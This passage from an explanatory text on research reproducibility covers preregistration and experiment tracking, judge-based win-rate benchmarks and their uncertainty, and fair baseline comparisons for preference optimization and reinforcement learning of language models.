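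Marin's contributor guidelines require anyone planning an experiment to open an issue, a numbered discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the issue, which the guidelines call "a preregistration", the contributor describes the planned change, the scale of the experiment, the metrics and the hypothesis or goal. The contributor then submits the code with a small test run and an estimate of the full cost. If reviewers approve, the full run goes ahead and the contributor adds the results to the original issue. Marin's *Experiments* explains that the issue number is part of the experiment's file name, and that the program produces a record from which readers can follow links to Weights & Biases.

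The project's team also registered a numerical forecast, predicting a loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). According to a summary on Backlist, the site that reproduces Liang's post, the team beat the prediction. That is good for the model, but a forecast can also be wrong by being too pessimistic. Registering an acceptable error in both directions would test the forecasting method more clearly.

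GitHub issues are a fairly weak form of registration because contributors can edit them. Under Marin's guidelines, contributors should update the description as work progresses. GitHub keeps an edit history, but readers will see earlier versions only if they check it. Contributors can also state a goal instead of a prediction, and it is hard for results to contradict a goal such as "improve the win rate". A stronger registration for a DPO experiment would include a specific prediction, for example that lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 will raise the win rate by at least two points over five named seeds, under a specified judge. The team could save this in a registry that doesn't allow later changes.

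Some decisions can't be registered at the start. When Marin rescued its unstable model, for example, the team opened new issues for the recovery attempts instead of rewriting the original plan. This keeps exploratory work separate from the test of a prediction without discouraging either.

### Hosted, self-hosted and local trackers

Trackers differ in where they keep the records. Weights & Biases offers hosting on its own servers. MLflow is open-source software that a team can run on its own server or on a single machine. Trackio, an open-source tracker from Hugging Face, stores runs on the developer's machine by default and can publish them as an online dashboard.

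| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | How records can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Weights & Biases | Easy to share by link | The company closes the service or the account |
| Self-hosted | MLflow on a team server | The team controls access | The server shuts down when the project ends |
| Local | Trackio | Works without an account | The disk fails or its owner leaves |

A hosted tracker is probably the best choice for a team that wants outsiders to see its logs during training. But its links last only as long as the service does, as users of the tracker Neptune discovered.

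On December 3, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a definitive agreement to acquire Neptune, which had worked with OpenAI on tools for comparing thousands of runs. The same day, Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service three months to export their data. It provided guides for moving to other trackers and a tool that saved the data as Parquet, a common file format for tables. It did not publish instructions for exporting the model registry, its catalog of saved models, until February 11, about three weeks before the deadline.

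The closing date moved from March 4 to March 5, and Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* gives the final time as noon UTC on March 6, 2026. Neptune then permanently deleted everything left on the service, including runs, metrics, uploaded files and reports. Users who had stored runs offline still had their local files but could no longer upload them.

An export saves the data, but not the links that authors have already printed. If a paper identifies a run only by a Neptune address, a reader now has no easy way to match it to an exported file. A paper should therefore print the run identifier itself and link to an archived copy. The archive should contain:

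- the full configuration, including changes made during the run
- every logged metric at its original step, not just an image of the curve
- sample outputs, console logs and each run's final status
- individual evaluation responses and verdicts
- checkpoint hashes and locations
- a table matching old run addresses to the archived files
- any analysis written inside the tracker's reports

Plain formats such as CSV, JSON and Parquet are safest because other programs can read them. For published results, a research repository such as Zenodo is better than a project website because it gives each version a permanent identifier that authors can cite. Checkpoints may be too large to store there, but the archive can include their hashes so that anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can verify it.

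Teams that self-host would still need an archive. Neptune also planned to delete its installation files for self-hosted customers on March 8. A team with an intact database but no copy of the software could have trouble opening the database after moving to a new server. An export is worth testing early by redrawing one published figure on a machine without the tracker installed.

### Complete logs of faulty experiments

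A tracker records whatever the program does, including its mistakes. Marin's abandoned final phase had an experiment number, a public log and a documented data mixture, but its training data contained test questions from GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team had corrected its preprocessing code to leave out the file containing them, but the computing cluster still held an older, cached copy of the dataset. Comparing hashes of the cached files with those of a clean copy would have exposed the difference.

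The team found the contamination because the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model with one prompt format, but got much more reasonable results with another. If the leaked questions had raised the score by a few points instead, the log would have looked just as complete, and the team might have reported the gain as genuine. Retraining the final phase raised the GSM8k score from 54.7 to 69.1, but the retraining also changed the data mixture and the shuffling method, so the 14.4-point increase doesn't measure the effect of contamination alone.

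The same limit applies to using the wrong reference model in DPO or a biased judge. Tracking helps someone find these faults later, but it doesn't guarantee that an experiment was sound.

### Cost and secrecy

Most of a run's record takes up little storage. Twenty metrics for each of the roughly 1,950 batches in the Reddit PPO run come to about 39,000 numbers, or 0.3 megabytes. Even the million summaries that the policy wrote during training would take up only about 200 megabytes as plain text. Saving them would give outsiders the exact data PPO trained on, which a seed alone may not reproduce.

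Checkpoints take up most of the storage. At two bytes per weight, the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes up nearly 14 gigabytes, and the twelve SFT, reward-model and PPO runs at that size would need about 166 gigabytes for their final weights alone. Optimizer states and intermediate checkpoints can multiply this several times. Teams can reasonably delete most intermediate checkpoints if they keep the ones used for published numbers and record which ones they deleted.

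Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. A detailed log can reveal a company's data sources, hardware, failed ideas and progress towards an unreleased model. Sample outputs may also contain users' private information. Even storing such logs with an outside company requires trust, and Neptune promised during its sale not to transfer customer content to OpenAI.

Companies can still keep complete private records and let an outside auditor inspect them. They can also publish a hash of the log when training ends, which an auditor can later use to check that nobody has changed the log since. Readers would still have to trust the auditor. A hash of a selective log also would not reveal which runs were missing, so the company would also need to register each run when it starts.

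## Evaluating the trained model and stating the uncertainty

Readers can use a complete log to trace a win rate back to the evaluation that produced it, but the log doesn't show how much the win rate would change with other prompts, another training seed or another judge. Researchers who have kept the judge's verdict on every prompt can estimate much of this uncertainty with a few short formulas.

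### How judge-based benchmarks produce a score

Cho and colleagues tested GAPO on AlpacaEval 2, which contains 805 instructions. The tested model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities.

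This judge strongly favors long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the reference model to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. They corrected for length by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + c\,\gamma_x\big)$$

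Here $a$ is the model's overall strength relative to the reference, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

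The correction is only partial. For GPT-4 Turbo, it shrank the gap between concise and verbose prompting from 41 points to 10, but for an older GPT-4 version only from 14 to 12. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone moved a DPO-trained model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard as a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with one GPT-4 version as judge and another as reference. The judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with the reference answer. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a run costs about $20 and the results agree with Chatbot Arena's rankings 98.6% of the time. Single verdicts are much less reliable. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct,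 the Arena-Hard judge with GPT-4o was right only 57% of the time. A ranking can still be accurate because it averages hundreds of verdicts and often compares models of very different quality. Two DPO variants of one base model may be nearly equal, so their ranking may be less reliable.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions. Its GPT-4 judge usually grades each answer from 1 to 10, so the result is an average grade, not a win rate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong LLM judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Arena-Hard 2.0, released in 2025, has new prompts and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as judge.

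### What to report with a win rate

| Item | What readers need | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Dated version, full prompt, sampling settings, order of the answers | Another version or prompt can reverse a close comparison |
| Reference responses | The exact file, not just the model's name | Weaker responses are easier to beat |
| Length | Raw and corrected win rates, average length | The judge may be rewarding length |
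| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, token limit | These change the answers that the judge sees |
| Chat template | Exact text or hash, including any system prompt | A wrong template can degrade every answer |
| Prompts | Number used, and number that failed or had no valid verdict | Dropping failures can raise the score |

*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference optimization, reports its decoding settings in full: 4,096 new tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. With top-p at 0.1, the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 10% probability, so if the top token has at least 10% on its own, it is always chosen. A reader who saw only the temperature would expect varied answers, but the sampling was nearly deterministic.

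The paper also notes that AlpacaEval caches the judge's verdicts by default. Rerunning the evaluation on the same answers may therefore return the saved verdicts and make the judge look perfectly consistent. Anyone measuring the judge's own randomness should turn this cache off.

### When the judge is no longer available

AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard specify `gpt-4-1106-preview` as the judge. OpenAI shut it off on March 26, 2026, according to a user's post in OpenAI Developer Forum's *Deprecation notice* and *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard interface. MT-Bench's judge, `gpt-4`, is due to retire in late 2026, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026).

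Newer judge models may not stay available much longer. An October 30, 2026 user thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If that is right, Arena-Hard 2.0 will lose one of its two judges less than two years after its release.

A researcher can tell from a failed request that the judge has gone, but some services substitute another model instead. Make sends the requests to GPT-4.1, though its menus might still display the old name. Microsoft's *model retirements* listed the same judge for an upgrade to GPT-4o on Azure, starting no sooner than March 10, 2025. A script with an unchanged configuration could therefore have collected verdicts from a different judge a year before OpenAI's own shutdown. For each verdict, the evaluation log should include the date, the provider and the model name returned.

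Old AlpacaEval 2 scores are still valid records of that judge's verdicts, and anyone with the saved verdicts can recompute the averages. But nobody can repeat the judging, and a new model's score from another judge doesn't belong in the same column. The best fix is to score the old and new models' saved answers with one new judge and publish both sets of scores for the old models. The reference answers are stored text and can be reused. The length correction needs more work, because Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty values $\gamma_x$ from the old judge's verdicts on more than 120 models.

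An open-weight judge avoids most of this, since researchers can archive its weights and cite their hash.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose the judge gives a simple win or loss on each of $n$ prompts, and the tested model wins a share $p$ of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 805 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/805} = 0.0176$, or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, each way, from 46.5% to 53.5%.

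Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of prompts, so the interval describes the average win rate over that population. AlpacaEval's developers chose instructions to represent the requests users made to one web demo, so the population is at best requests like those, not everything people might ask a model.

AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities rather than binary votes, so the standard error of its win rate is the standard deviation of the 805 probabilities divided by $\sqrt{805}$. A standard deviation of 40 points, for example, would give a standard error of 1.4 points. The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so neither formula applies directly. Researchers can instead use a bootstrap, in which they draw 805 prompts from the original set with replacement, refit the regression, and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the resulting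 win rates estimates the standard error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits uncertainty into prediction noise, which comes from sampling a model's answers, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds.

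Miller advises against lowering the temperature to try to remove the noise with less compute. If the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions, a temperature of zero makes its answer to each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also means evaluating a different model from the one people will use.

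### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answer the same prompts, researchers can pair the verdicts by prompt, just as they can pair runs by seed. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their verdicts across prompts. With a standard error of 1.76 for each model, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points if $r$ is zero and 1.8 if $r$ is 0.5.

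In a hypothetical comparison, model A beats the reference on 117 prompts where model B loses to it, B beats the reference on 85 prompts where A loses, and the two models have the same verdict on the other 603. A is ahead by 32 prompts, or 4.0 points. The correlation between their verdicts is about 0.5, so the paired interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9 points, which includes zero. Readers need the individual verdicts, or at least the correlation, to calculate the paired interval.

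### Adding the variation between training seeds

The intervals so far describe particular checkpoints. For a claim about a training *method*, researchers also have to add the spread between training seeds. With $T$ trained models and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ between seeds, the combined standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{prompt}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{T}}$$

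With 805 prompts, a win rate of 50% and a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| Training seeds | Prompt term | Seed term | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

Going from three seeds to ten barely reduces the total uncertainty, because testing every model on the same 805 prompts leaves the uncertainty from the choice of prompts unchanged. Using four times as many prompts with three seeds would reduce the total to 1.2 points.

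The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, that nobody selected the seeds by their results, and that the error from the choice of seeds is independent of the error from the choice of prompts. It also needs a reliable estimate of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, and three runs are too few for that. If the spread between runs includes noise from sampling their answers, the formula counts that noise twice.

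The table also somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because it attributes the whole 1.76 to the choice of benchmark prompts. Part of it is prediction noise, which averaging over several models reduces. The rest is data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts and stays the same however many seeds researchers add. If two thirds of the variance is prediction noise, as in Miller's example, the total for three seeds would be about 1.6. Researchers can account for this reduction by averaging the three models' verdicts on each prompt and then calculating the standard error across prompts.

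Accounting for variation between seeds can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose the 4-point lead of model A over model B is an average over three training seeds for each method, with the same prompt noise as before. Adding a seed-variance term for each method raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.1 points, and the interval becomes −0.2 to 8.2. Because the interval now includes zero, the evidence that method A beats method B falls just short of the usual threshold, even though the evidence that checkpoint A beats checkpoint B on such prompts was reasonably good.

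### The dispute over small test sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this method for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

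The simplest failure occurs at the extremes. If a model passes every test, $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval has no width. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts. The normal approximation puts the true rate at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%. The Wilson interval for a proportion is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

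with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For nine correct answers out of 30, it runs from 16.7% to 47.9%, compared with 13.6% to 46.4% under the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1, so their average includes many models near the extremes, where the normal approximation is worst. At a true win rate of 50%, the usual interval with 100 prompts would contain the true rate 94.3% of the time. With 805 prompts and a 50% win rate, the ends of the usual and Wilson intervals differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The choice of interval therefore hardly affects AlpacaEval 2 scores in the middle of the range, but it matters for small safety tests, subcategories and near-perfect scores. Since the Wilson interval takes one line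 of code and is no worse on large samples, researchers may as well use it for any binary score.

The two sides also disagree about the bootstrap. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, while Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against it for fewer than 100 items, and his software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15.

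Related questions cause a larger error than the choice between these formulas. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from a benchmark that turns each school mathematics question into a template with many variants. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary intervals were equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

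A standard correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores from the same source. With $m = 10$ and Qiu's estimate of $\rho = 0.74$, the factor is 2.8. When problems shared templates, estimating $\rho$ from other questions restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. Resampling the ten templates gave only 85% coverage, because ten are too few to measure how much templates vary. In MT-Bench, scores on the two turns of each question are also correlated, so its 160 answers are not 160 independent observations.

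### When the judge is wrong

All of these intervals are computed as if the judge's verdict were the quantity of interest. If the claim is about what *people* prefer, the judge's errors matter too, and adding prompts doesn't remove them. A judge that overrates one model by two points will still do so with ten thousand prompts, and the interval will then be narrow enough to make the false lead look certain.

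Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, so high agreement doesn't justify treating the judge's scores as human scores. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human verdicts to estimate and remove the judge's bias. In the simplest version, the corrected win rate is the judge's win rate on all prompts plus the average of the human verdict minus the judge's on the prompts that people labeled.

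Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 55% on 805 prompts. People label 100 of those prompts, and their win rate on them is 4 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected figure is 51%. If people and the judge disagree on 20 of the 100, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 4.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the judge's verdicts alone. The 100 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, so including the judge's verdicts reduces it only slightly.

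That fits Arawjo's rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of evenly split verdicts has a squared correlation of only 0.36. Giving the judge's scores less weight, as Arawjo's software does, would lower the standard error in this example to about 4.1. A claim about human preferences comes with a much wider interval or requires many more human labels.

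### How evaluation settings move a score

A standard error also leaves out changes in the evaluation setup. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured several of these on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems with checkable answers, not judges, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to win rates. These are their results on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems:

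| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | Standard deviation mostly 3 to 7 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |

The seed figures come from their later tests of more than thirty models. Elsewhere they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Independent sampling on 30 fixed problems can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably the range between the best and worst seeds. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was usually below 2 points.

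Some of the hardware and software effects may also be due to chance. With ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of about 6 points, the averages from five identical clusters would typically span about 4 points. The observed span of 8 points is larger, but hardware may not account for all of it. The software comparison used only three seeds, and its 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors.

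The effects of prompts and token limits are easier to explain. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, and a low token limit cut off long solutions before they reached the answer. Both problems can occur in a preference evaluation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. The tuning should use different questions from the final test. Otherwise, choosing the best of eleven temperatures on 30 problems will favor whichever one scored well by chance.

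Evaluations that involve no sampling can vary too. The RewardBench software tests how often a reward model scores the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user whose result changed from 42.9% to 47.6% and then 48.0% as the batch size went from one to two to three. The developers found a similar jump when they changed the batch size from one to five, which altered the accuracy on 985 pairs by the equivalent of 45 pairs.

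They traced the variation to several causes. The program sometimes cut off the end token, where the reward model should give its score. The user had also chosen the wrong chat template. A separate fault affected DeBERTa models, which some developers use as reward models. Five copies of the same text in one batch should have got identical scores, but the scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74.

Turning off truncation and adding the padding on the left made the results more stable but not identical:

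| Reward model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average score gap between preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, correctly implemented model | 76.4% | 77.6% | 2.6 |
| Older OpenAssistant model | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.8 |
| Beaver cost model | 45.2% | 46.1% | −0.2 |

Batch size changed the scores of these three models by about one point each, which doesn't support the developers' expectation that models with a wider gap would be less sensitive to small numerical errors. Even when the average gap is wide, many individual pairs can be nearly tied, and those are the pairs that flip. The developers concluded that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind. A one-point lead on RewardBench therefore means little unless both models ran with the same batch size, template and padding, and the lead persists when the batch size changes.

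## Comparing a method with its baselines

A baseline, the method or model that researchers compare a new one against, needs as much tuning as the new method. If a team tries twenty configurations of its own method and one of DPO, its method will probably score higher even when the evaluation is sound and the two methods are equally good. Baselines often get less tuning because the paper looks better when they do badly.

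### What to hold equal

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same checkpoint, train on the same data, and are evaluated with the same prompts, judge and software. They also get the same tuning budget, and the researchers set the rule for choosing each method's best configuration before they see any test scores.

Some papers give each method the same settings instead of the same amount of tuning. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a variant called HyPO, using a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a $\beta$ of 0.01 for both. These values come from the DPO recipe for Zephyr, an earlier chat model. Sharing settings is a reasonable way to isolate one change to the loss, but it can't show which method is better when each has settings that suit it.

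In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family with DPO on a dense grid of settings. Performance depended strongly on choices such as the learning rate and $\beta$, and Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune them for each model, dataset and evaluation. The settings that minimized validation loss were only weakly related to the ones that did best on benchmarks, so two teams could follow the same fixed rule of choosing the lowest validation loss and both end up with badly tuned models.

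*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a better rule for DPO and PPO, which selects hyperparameters and checkpoints by win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without using the AlpacaEval scores reported later.

Stating what the team did not tune also helps. *Olmo 3* (2025) swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs and kept everything else fixed, including a $\beta$ of 5. (Because the loss averages over tokens, this value is less extreme than it looks.) Readers can then tell that another $\beta$ might have done better.

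### How extra trials produce a gain

Suppose the scores of $k$ runs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected score of the best run is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_k\, s, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, k\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $z$.

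| Runs tried, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 |

If a method and its baseline are identical and their scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of one point, a team that reports the best of 20 runs of its method and a single run of the baseline will find an average gain of about 1.9 points. Reporting the best of five baseline runs would cut this false gain to about 0.7 points.

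If the 20 runs differ only in their seeds, the whole gain is luck, and retraining with fresh seeds will remove it, much as GAPO's score fell with new seeds. If the runs also differ in their hyperparameters, part of the gain is real. When settings and luck each account for half the variance, the best of 20 runs keeps about 0.9 points of its gain after retraining. The model is better by that amount, but the baseline might have gained as much from the same search, so a fair comparison needs equal tuning budgets even when the final runs use fresh seeds.

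Choosing a checkpoint by its test score has a similar effect. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the verdicts on different checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, about 1.2 points of that error is specific to each checkpoint. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then score about 2.3 points too high. Selecting the checkpoint on a separate set of prompts avoids this.

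### Performance as a function of the budget

Teams can't always afford equal budgets, and a reader may have a smaller one than either team. Dodge and colleagues addressed this in *Show Your Work*, the paper behind the ACL checklist. They proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. If a team has run $B$ trials and sorted their scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$, the expected best of $n$ trials is

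$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)} \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that the trial ranked $i$ is the best of $n$ random draws, with repeats allowed. As a hypothetical example, suppose five trials of method A score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 60, and five trials of method B score 54, 54, 55, 55 and 56:

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
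| 1 | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 57.6 | 55.7 |

Anyone who can run only one or two trials should expect a higher score from B than from A. A conventional table would hide this, because it would show only the best scores, 60 for A and 56 for B, and A would look four points better.

The curve needs no new training, because a complete log already contains the trials. It assumes that the team sampled its configurations at random from a fixed range. If the range is bad, a good method will look poor at every budget. Trials also take different amounts of computing time, so for PPO and DPO it is fairer to plot the curve against that time.

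### Copied baselines and badly configured ones

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves a training run, but that score may come from a different evaluation than the new method's. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the evaluation settings behind 21 open reasoning models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of sampled answers per problem from 1 to 64. Across the models, developers had used seven named evaluation programs as well as their own code. If a table copies scores from several of these papers, the differences between them may reflect the evaluations as much as the models.

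If the baseline's checkpoint is public, researchers can evaluate it themselves and report their score beside the original one. If the two scores differ greatly, they need to explain why before comparing the baseline with a new method.

Retraining a baseline brings a different risk, because the new configuration may be worse than its developers' own. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 algorithms into one codebase and trained 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

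Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 throughout, while SimPO's developers used 2.0 to 2.5. Li also set SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. With Li's values, the model reaches the margin only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is $\gamma/\beta = 5$ higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. That target is nearly impossible to reach, so the result is good evidence against SimPO with these settings but weak evidence against SimPO as its developers configure it.

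### A dispute over underreported baselines

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning even with hardly any useful feedback. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular examples of these in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and found that the baselines were often much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated starting model. They suggest that better prompts, answer parsing, temperatures and token limits could have produced the same gains without training.

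The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark when training rewarded its answers at random. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, gives the disputed baselines as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. The table applies the higher baseline to the gains in the paper's first version:

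| Reward during training | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

Measured against the higher baseline, random rewards still help, but they produce less than half the gain from correct rewards instead of three quarters. That would weaken the paper's claim that random rewards nearly match correct ones.

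The last column assumes that a better evaluation would raise the starting model's score but not the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rescore the trained models, so they couldn't test this assumption. If the better evaluation raised every score by 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. They also concede that some of the official baselines used worked examples in the prompt, which is not entirely fair to a trained model tested without them.

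Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same software to evaluate Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three other models trained from it, and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. The corrected gain of 13.9 points for true rewards is within that range, while the reported gain of 28.8 is above it. The training recipes differed, so this is only suggestive evidence that the reported baseline was too low.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the findings hold across several prompts. It also reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards had added through training. The team is right that no single baseline is correct for such a model. But this also supports the critics, because a comparison with one arbitrary prompt can't distinguish learning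 to reason from learning to handle the prompt.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that odd rewards might prompt Qwen2.5 to recall benchmark answers, since its training data came from the web, including code repositories that contain benchmark problems with solutions. Training with the same rewards did little for a Llama model. A comparison that uses only one model family can't rule out recall.

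### What remained of published reinforcement learning gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) also rescored models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Following their own advice, they tuned the decoding settings for each model and used ten evaluation seeds on AIME. These models all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
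| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but the model showed no significant improvement in the new tests. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues judge that FastCuRL's gain on the 2024 problems did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems, which they attribute to overfitting. This judgment is slightly harsh, because a $t$-test on the printed figures gives $t = 2.3$ for FastCuRL on the 2025 problems, just above the usual threshold of 2.1. With so many models and benchmarks, though, a few results would pass that threshold by chance.

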